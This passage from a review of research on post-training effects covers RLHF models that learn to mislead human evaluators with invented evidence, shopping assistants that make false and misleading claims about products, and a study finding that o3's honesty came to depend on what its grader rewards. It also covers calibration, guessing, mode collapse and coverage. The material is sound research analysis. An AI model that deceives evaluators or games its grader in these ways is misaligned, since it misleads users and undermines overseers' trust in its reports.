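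The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and included plausible statistics afterwards. The trained model also contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow after training, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

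To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness alone. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased much less than with the original rewards. Only the reward differed, so this is good evidence that the original rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning alone. Whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect depends on how closely it resembles the experimental set-up.

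### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading task did not resemble ordinary RLHF. They had planned to build on the original code, and at first they reproduced its result: reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

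The code turned out to cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but not the story, so they could not tell real quotations from invented ones. Because the language model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward models could not check it, they could reward little other than a convincing argument.

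The original paper does not explain this. A table in its appendix omits the story from the inputs of both the reward models and the language model, so a reader could not have noticed that their inputs differed.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model by changing several parts of the setup. They gave the full story to both the model being trained and the reward model. Llama-2 cannot take such long inputs, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked the model to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

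This is strong evidence that the original result depended on its set-up, but the cause remains unclear. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the story, but kept the new language model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing story text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it is not enough on its own to make accuracy fall. The change of model or of instructions must also matter, and nobody has tested the two separately. This result contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that the missing information entirely accounts for the reward hacking.

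The re-examination also did not repeat the human study, and it repaired only one of the three settings. It counts reward hacking only when accuracy falls while reward rises, which excludes the pattern that the original study reported, where a model becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat. The repaired model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those wrong answers may or may not have become more convincing.

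Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long document and popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of very weak supervision, but it does not justify describing the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. A hurried rater can still skim the passage, as the evaluators in the study did, whereas the reward model was not given the passage at all.

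The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they doubt these limits explain most of the effect. The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass the kind of tests that people write in ten minutes. Since the reward was based on two easy tests, the experiment mainly shows what happens when developers check programs too lightly.

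### Claims that ignore the facts

In the reading task, the model usually lacked the information it needed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models that had the relevant facts in their prompts. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The paper measures four kinds:

- empty rhetoric, which is fluent but has no substance;
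- paltering, which uses true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks;
- weasel words, which are vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest";
- unverified claims, which are confident assertions without evidence.

The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They were versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B that acted as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of features for three products, but the customer could not. The customer asked which products had a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and decided what to buy. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations before finding out whether the chosen product met the requirement. Both papers call the training RLHF, but it used no human ratings.

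*Machine Bullshit* reports how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had the requested feature:

| Feature in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8B, before and after | Llama-2-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5%, 97.8% | 76.5%, 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9%, 84.5% | 22.3%, 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8%, 67.9% | 18.8%, 70.9% |

After training, both assistants told most customers that the product had the feature, whatever the table showed. To find out whether the models could still read the table correctly, Liang and colleagues asked them about the feature in a multiple-choice question. They treated the probability of the answer as the model's belief, and compared it with the claim made to the customer, using what they call the Bullshit Index:

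index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the belief and the claim, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. If the assistant says yes when its belief is high and no when it is low, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If it says yes equally often whatever its belief, r is 0 and the index is 1. A low index does not prove honesty, because a consistent liar's claims would also depend on its beliefs, giving an r near −1 and an index near 0.

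Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly stopped the model from reporting the truth, rather than confusing it about what was true. The multiple-choice answer is also a model output, so it is an imperfect measure of belief. But if the model still answers correctly when asked one way, it can probably still read the table.

The four kinds of bullshit also became more common, by the following amounts, which are apparently percentage points:

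| Kind | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

BullshitEval is a set of 2,400 scenarios in which the model plays roles such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. The models had trained only on shopping, where the narrow reward did a great deal of damage, and the increases were much smaller elsewhere. The effect was smaller still on the general tests in *RLHS*. Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding hallucination fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and its sycophancy score (lower is better) rose from 0.685 to 0.700.

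Another language model, o3-mini, assigned the four labels. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people hardly agreed on which labels applied. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18. o3-mini agreed with the majority of participants in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of participants agreed. The increases in rhetoric and weasel words therefore depend on a definition that people apply inconsistently. The figures for false claims about products are more reliable because the feature table shows what is true, although a language model also classified those claims.

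Liang and colleagues then looked at which kinds of bullshit were associated with worse purchases. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0. With the other three kinds held constant, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. The reduction associated with unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. These are correlations across conversations, so some other feature of the paltering answers could have contributed to the worse purchases.

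The before-and-after comparisons do not show which part of the training caused the problem. *RLHS* provides better evidence, because it also trained assistants on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned whether the product met the requirement. The two kinds of training differed mainly in what the rater knew. In a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios, participants rated the two assistants almost equally straight after the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned what they had bought, their average rating was 2.65 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.71 for the other. They regretted 64% of purchases made with the assistant trained on immediate ratings, compared with 23% for the other.

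This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the reward. Most of the harm came from asking raters to rate advice before they could know whether it was good. The participants were real people, unlike the raters in training, but the ten scenarios, which had pre-written replies, are a small sample of what customers might ask.

### Siding with the grader

An assistant trained on customer satisfaction may learn only to be optimistic about products. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards, and telling the truth only when the grader seems to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the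 developers.

They separated the two by training copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model has no described behaviour to copy. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, what it has learned about the grader must be affecting its code.

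Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four saved copies from an o3 training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They used three features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones in all three conflicts. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

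Another experiment tested honesty, since quotation marks have no bearing on truth. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these roles.

| Copy of the model | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
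|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the early copy, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task as when it rewarded honesty. For the late copy, they were about 68 times as high. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy kept its promise more often than the early copy did in either condition. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader would reward, rather than simply making it less honest. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

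The method may be somewhat biased towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. But a model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model, which started out favouring the grader. A constant bias would not explain why the tendency grew from one copy to the next.

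Only reinforcement learning separates the early and late copies, so the change cannot come from the model's earlier training to imitate example answers. But the study had no parallel run with a different reward, so it does not show which rewards caused the change or whether a more accurate grader would have prevented it. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later copies absorb the documents better, and found none sufficient.

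They also tested models trained with reinforcement learning that encourages cheating on tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, and the earlier course project on Olmo 3 did not find this effect. The o3 results come from coding and computer tasks, so they do not establish that a chat model would answer factual questions in this way.

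### Confidence during training

Concern that post-training harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. OpenAI compared the model only before and after all of post-training, so the report does not show whether the reward, the example answers or something else caused the decline.

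In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during RLVR alone. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, and tested it on the AIME 2024 competition with eight attempts per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence with a version of expected calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model became more accurate, but its confidence increased by more than its accuracy justified.

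Most of the overconfidence was present before this training began, when the calibration error was 0.312. Qwen3-8B's developer had already post-trained the model. Ma and colleagues also found calibration errors above 0.3 in every model they tested on another set of competition problems. Their experiment shows that more RLVR made existing overconfidence somewhat worse, but doesn't show where it began.

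The confidence measure is also unclear. The paper defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, but a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 99.97% to score 0.88. The reported figures may therefore be averages over tokens or cover only the final answer. If they are averages over tokens, part of the rise may only reflect the model settling on one way of writing its solutions, rather than becoming more confident in its answers.

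Ma and colleagues' mathematical explanation overstates what the reward requires. They claim that, without a bonus for randomness, any model that maximises average accuracy must put all its probability on a single solution. But several correct solutions can share the probability without lowering accuracy, so the concentration must come from the way training proceeds, such as the drift described earlier. They then argue, more plausibly, that a model that has learned to write with near-certainty on its training problems will tend to do so on similar new problems, including those it gets wrong.

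The effect of the reward also depends on the kind of confidence. RLVR acts directly on the probabilities of answers, but not on the confidence a model states in words. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it claims to be 60% or 99% sure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows formally that a reward for correctness alone favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

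Stated confidence can still change during such training, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, but the reward does nothing to keep it accurate. Developers can add a reward for well-calibrated confidence, and trials of such rewards are covered with the other remedies. A learned reward model, by contrast, can score the stated confidence directly, and the reward models in the hedging audit would reward a model for sounding sure.

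### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A correctness reward is neutral about how sure the model claims to be, but not about whether it answers at all. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected score is

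guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

saying "I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 68 on average. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, although it gives 32 false answers on average and the first gives none.

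A penalty for wrong answers can remove the advantage of guessing. If each wrong answer loses c points, the expected score for a guess is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The guessing model would then score 68 − 32 = 36, and the cautious one would still score 60. At a 20% chance, any penalty above a quarter of a point makes "I don't know" the better choice.

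The same arithmetic applies during RLVR. Suppose the model guesses 80% of the time on one of the uncertain questions and admits that it doesn't know the other 20%. Each guess has a 20% chance of being right, so the average reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Relative to this average, a correct guess is worth 0.84, while a wrong guess and an honest admission are both worth −0.16. On average, a guess is worth 0.04, so training makes guessing more common and admissions rarer.

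This is not entirely harmful on the training questions, because the model can eventually learn the correct answers. But on new questions where it is just as uncertain, it has learned to attempt an answer without learning the correct one. The argument shows only the direction of the incentive. Its size depends on how often the model initially says "I don't know" and how many of the training questions are too hard for it. If a model never declines to answer during training, the reward can neither discourage nor encourage doing so.

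Evidence from trained models fits the prediction. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared how many factual questions different models declined, how accurate they were on the questions both models in a comparison attempted, and how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The main difference was that models with stronger RLVR attempted far more questions. Measuring accuracy only on shared questions is sensible, because a model that attempts more questions also takes on harder ones, so its overall accuracy could fall even if it knew just as much. But the models may also have differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect, as an experiment that changed only the penalty for wrong answers would.

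Guessing and overconfidence are separate faults, though they often appear together. A correctness reward does not penalise a model for giving its best guess and adding that it is only 20% sure. A reader who sees the 20% can discount the answer, so guessing does much less harm when the stated confidence is accurate. The 32 false answers in the example mislead readers mainly when the model presents them in the same way as answers it knows.

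## Where in training variety is lost

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, is the best-known early report that post-training makes a model's answers less varied, though it attributed the effect to the wrong method. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which follows instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to the question. It often put more than 99% probability on a single next token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that evens out the token probabilities, did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

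The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. Within two weeks the author added a correction, because several credible sources had said OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. By then the author had spent months describing the model's oddities to dozens of people as effects of RLHF, and nobody had objected. The explanation had seemed satisfying because reinforcement learning often does narrow the range of a model's answers.

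The correction did not rule out human ratings as a cause. OpenAI had said that the instruction-following models it offered to customers were trained on the same feedback data as its RLHF models, by a "similar but slightly different" method. The post also recounts an anecdote about a model that OpenAI had over-optimised for positive sentiment, whose stories all eventually reached a wedding party. RLHF and at least one other training method can therefore cause this loss of variety.

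In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF fairly by applying both to the same starting model and the same tasks. RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models, but their summaries were more alike, both when they summarised one text repeatedly and when they summarised different texts. On general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety, so the effect of RLHF on variety depended on the task.

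Later studies reached different conclusions about which stage was responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that attributed the loss in creative tasks to reward-based training, one that attributed the loss in stories to DPO, and one that attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. The first, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), also found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, namely how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and how much its finished answers differ. None of the three tested whether the training data, rather than the method, caused the loss.

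### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues addressed this with the Olmo 3 family, whose developer released copies of the model from every stage. Three routes lead from the same base model, which has 7 billion parameters:

- Think learns to reason in writing before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
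- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR follow, with the same RLVR stage as Think.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. It has six versions, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues tested all 13 models, including the base model and the intermediate copies, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between repeated answers to a prompt, leaving out any written reasoning. The table gives the change in variety at each stage in percentage points, with the base model at 100%.

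| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but lost variety at different stages. Preference training reduced Instruct's variety by 23 points and Think's by only 4, probably because Think had little left to lose. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced variety in one model and slightly increased it in the other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct in a single stage. The method used is therefore a poor guide to how much variety a training run will remove.

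SFT can also increase variety, and it did so for Instruct despite the figure of −38. Instruct's SFT started from the copy of Think that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model, and raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason, though they add that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

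They conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse. Their results support this better for when variety is lost than for how much remains, since both routes ended with roughly a third of the base model's variety. They acknowledge this and suggest that raising the final level would require changing the algorithm. But Think and Instruct are not independent trials, because Instruct started from Think's weights. A third route that starts from the base model and uses human-written SFT data would better test whether the final level is fixed.

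Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the sameness by making the Think models answer without it. They concluded that variety did not recover on any task. Their measurements support this for most tasks, but variety in summaries roughly doubled. For summaries of Reddit posts, the average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Suppressing the reasoning also made some summaries much worse, so part of the recovered variety may consist of mistakes.

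### Why the SFT loss may still come from rewards

Most of the loss in the table appears under SFT, but rewards may have caused some of it, because the teachers had already been through post-training. If R1's reinforcement learning had narrowed its answers, a model that imitates them inherits the narrowness, and the loss appears in the SFT column. The study does not separate what the teachers lost to rewards from what the student lost by copying only two teachers.

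Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models to imitate people's answers to three large opinion surveys, rather than to optimise a reward. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical variety of every model's answers came within 10% of the human level on every survey. With very few examples, the variety of Qwen3.5-2B's answers to one survey first fell to less than half its starting level. Imitation can therefore narrow a model's answers when the examples are few, but it doesn't have to when they are numerous and varied. These were multiple-choice answers, which are much easier to match than the full range of human prose.

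The other problem is that the 93% for RL-Zero comes from models that had changed little, and a model whose answers have hardly changed will keep its variety under any method. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if they were equally good. Variety also differed somewhat with the kind of reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and versions rewarded for working code kept 88%.

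An earlier family from the same developer gives a less lopsided picture. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer in stated proportions, so there was no doubt about how much variety was wanted. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to correct the result. If a model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and always answers A, the distance is 0.3. For OLMo 2 the average distance grew at every stage:

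| Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

Here SFT and DPO did about equal damage, and RLVR added a little more. Jang and colleagues also scaled SFT's change to the model's weights. The distance was 0.24 with none of the change, 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it. In another model family, Qwen2.5, further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect, so extra training alone does not explain it. Mistral 7B, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, also did much worse than its base model, at 0.45 against 0.20. This failure can therefore occur without a reward stage, although a reward stage can make it worse.

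### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the loss is an improvement, because part of a base model's variety consists of different mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared how far the distance between answers fell among all 16 answers to a prompt with how far it fell among only the correct ones.

Suppose the average distance for the base model is 0.30 over all answers and 0.20 over correct answers, and the trained model scores 0.10 on both. The total loss is 0.20. Correct answers account for a loss of 0.10, so half of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors. The real results varied greatly between tasks:

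| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable conditions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The figure for HumanEval may be too low. Measures of meaning designed for prose can miss differences between programs that do the same job, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the programs' structure. On that measure, Think's correct programs looked much more uniform than the base model's. But the paper's text compares a HumanEval figure for Think with an MBPP figure for the base model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

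Variety in mathematics falls only slightly in absolute terms, because even the base model had few distinct approaches to school problems. On GSM8K, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, equivalent to 1.7 distinct answers. The finished models gave about 15 correct answers out of 16, equivalent to 1.3 to 1.6 distinct answers.

Even so, sameness limits the gains from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by drawing several answers and taking the most frequent. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Much of that difference arises because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both scored about 49% on algebra. Voting raised the score of an RL-Zero model by 15 points and that of Think, with its reasoning suppressed, by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers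 were about twice as varied. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the most frequent answer was often the misconception, and voting lowered every model's accuracy.

### Different words, same content

When variety of meaning fell, variety of wording often rose, as in the stories mentioned earlier. This can happen because the wording index counts distinct words and short phrases across all 16 answers, with a correction for length. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter can share hardly any five-word phrases, so they score as varied even though the subject and plot are the same.

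The index pools the answers, so it also rises when each answer repeats itself less. Base models often repeat themselves, and SFT on fluent examples tends to correct this. That probably explains part of the rise, though Karouzos and colleagues did not test it. On GSM8K, where there is less room for rich prose, variety of wording fell as well, from 0.45 for the base model to 0.32 for Think.

Answers can also be close in meaning without agreeing. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Yet its answers to the same prompt still contradicted each other more than they supported each other, according to a classifier that detects contradictions, while Instruct's did not. Think may have been expressing several positions in similar language, or it may have been inconsistent, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would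 have to look for a specific viewpoint to find out whether it has disappeared.

### When a drop in variety is no loss

Some loss of variety is intended. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a statement being true, it should reply "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times out of five, because a user who asks only once would otherwise get an answer that depends on chance.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the measured loss is of this harmless kind. They found that post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer answers that each combine information a base model spreads over several. Suppose a user asks why a bridge collapsed, and there were four causes. A base model might name a different cause in each of four answers, while a post-trained model lists all four every time. The post-trained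 model's answers vary less, but a user who asks only once gets all four causes instead of one.

This argument is strongest for questions of fact and advice. It doesn't apply to stories, since a good story cannot contain the plots of ten others, and it doesn't help when a model has to give a single recommendation. It also doesn't show how the longer answer treats the positions it gathers, because an answer can mention a view and still dismiss it. To test whether longer answers gather positions in this way, researchers should count the distinct points across a whole set of answers, as well as measure how far apart the answers are.

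Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted variety only among answers that met a quality standard. By this measure, preference-trained models offered more variety than base or SFT models, mainly because they produced more good answers, not because any given number of good answers was more varied. For example, if only four of a base model's 16 programs work, it offers at most four useful alternatives. A preference-trained model with 15 working programs of six kinds offers six, even though many of the programs are near-copies.

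Both results can be true because they measure different things. Someone who wants as many usable ideas as possible from a fixed number of draws should count the distinct good ones, and may well be better off with the trained model. Checking whether the model has stopped using a valid approach instead means comparing correct answers only with other correct answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did.

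A base model's variety is not necessarily the right amount, so the choice of comparison also matters. When Skobelev and colleagues compared models with human programmers, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people had, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. But the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety could come from mistakes.

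On the opinion surveys, where no answer is a mistake, the result looked more like collapse. The researchers gave the models a demographic description and asked them to answer as such a person would. Three of the four models gave answers that covered a third to two thirds as many effective choices as those of real respondents from the same group, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. The study shows that post-trained models are not always less varied than people. It does not show how varied these models were before instruction training, because all four had already been through it.

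### Better single answers, fewer problems solved

In mathematics and programming, a loss of variety can mean that some problems become unsolvable in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

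1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The averages over the two problems are:

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once. But given 128 attempts and a way to check them, the base model solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only one.

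Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, by nearly 30 points in one comparison, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run they tracked, accuracy with one attempt kept rising while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

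Luck could account for some of the base models' successes after many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but that is too few problems to settle much. They found a similar pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck therefore explains the overall result poorly, though it may inflate scores on some benchmarks.

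Yue and colleagues also conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and cannot go beyond it. They support this by showing that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models. The conclusion is a reasonable description of those training runs but would be too strong as a general limit on reinforcement learning, and they say themselves that longer training, better exploration and interaction over several turns might overcome that limit. Going from one success in a thousand attempts to success on most of them is also a large gain in ability for anyone who cannot check a thousand answers.

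The closed-form optimum raises the probability of every correct answer, so the loss of coverage must come from training falling short of that optimum. One cause, explained in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that training has no correct answer to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 2% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 28% of batches, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so in fewer than 2%. Training on easier problems also changes the same weights, which may make the rare solution even rarer.

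The same paper argues that a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. It sensibly proposes testing whether the trained model, given the same large number of attempts, can solve problems that the base model never solved. If it can, the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to standard RLVR, not to verifiable rewards in general.

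Training without RLVR also seems able to improve accuracy at one attempt while reducing it over many. Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which SFT did this. In their own data, Think solved more HumanEval problems than Instruct at one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer within 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). Both models had been through the same kind of reinforcement learning, so its presence alone cannot explain the reversal. Coverage hardly fell on the easier GSM8K problems, where the base model and all the trained models solved 94 to 97% within 16 attempts.

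Imitation can extend a model's range too. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, added ways of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) disputes the common view that SFT only memorises its examples while reinforcement learning teaches skills that transfer to new problems. With a careful mixture of examples, and as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning would use, SFT generalised better, and the paper links this to wider coverage of rare methods. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which SFT on two teachers narrowed the range of answers and SFT on a broader mixture widened it again.

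### Asking for the other side

A narrow default matters less if a user can get a different answer by asking for one. Collapsed models can still produce on request some of the answers they no longer produce by chance. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution much more accurately than it could sample from it. When they asked it to draw single answers in stated proportions, its average distance from the target was 0.52, compared with 0.03 when they asked it to describe the proportions in one reply.

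In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) found that one-sided training can damage even a model's ability to give another view on request. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to choose only one end, and repeated this for both ends of six values. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

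On questions held back from training, they ran three tests:

- They asked the question neutrally, to find the model's default.
- They told the model to answer according to one end of the value, then according to the other. The model passed only if it followed both instructions.
- They asked which of the two options expressed a given end, to find out whether the model could recognise it. Again it had to be right for both ends.

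Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions after seeing only a small part of the data. Their ability to follow instructions to take the other side started high and then declined, almost to zero in Llama 3.1. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. With either method, a smaller β made the model harder to steer after the same number of steps. The effects extended to work and family life, two topics left out of training. Since SFT was enough to cause the damage, the one-sided examples appear to matter more than the reward.

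A model might fail to give the other side's answer because it refuses, or because it can no longer recognise that answer. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the other side's answer. A smaller number of cases looked like refusal.

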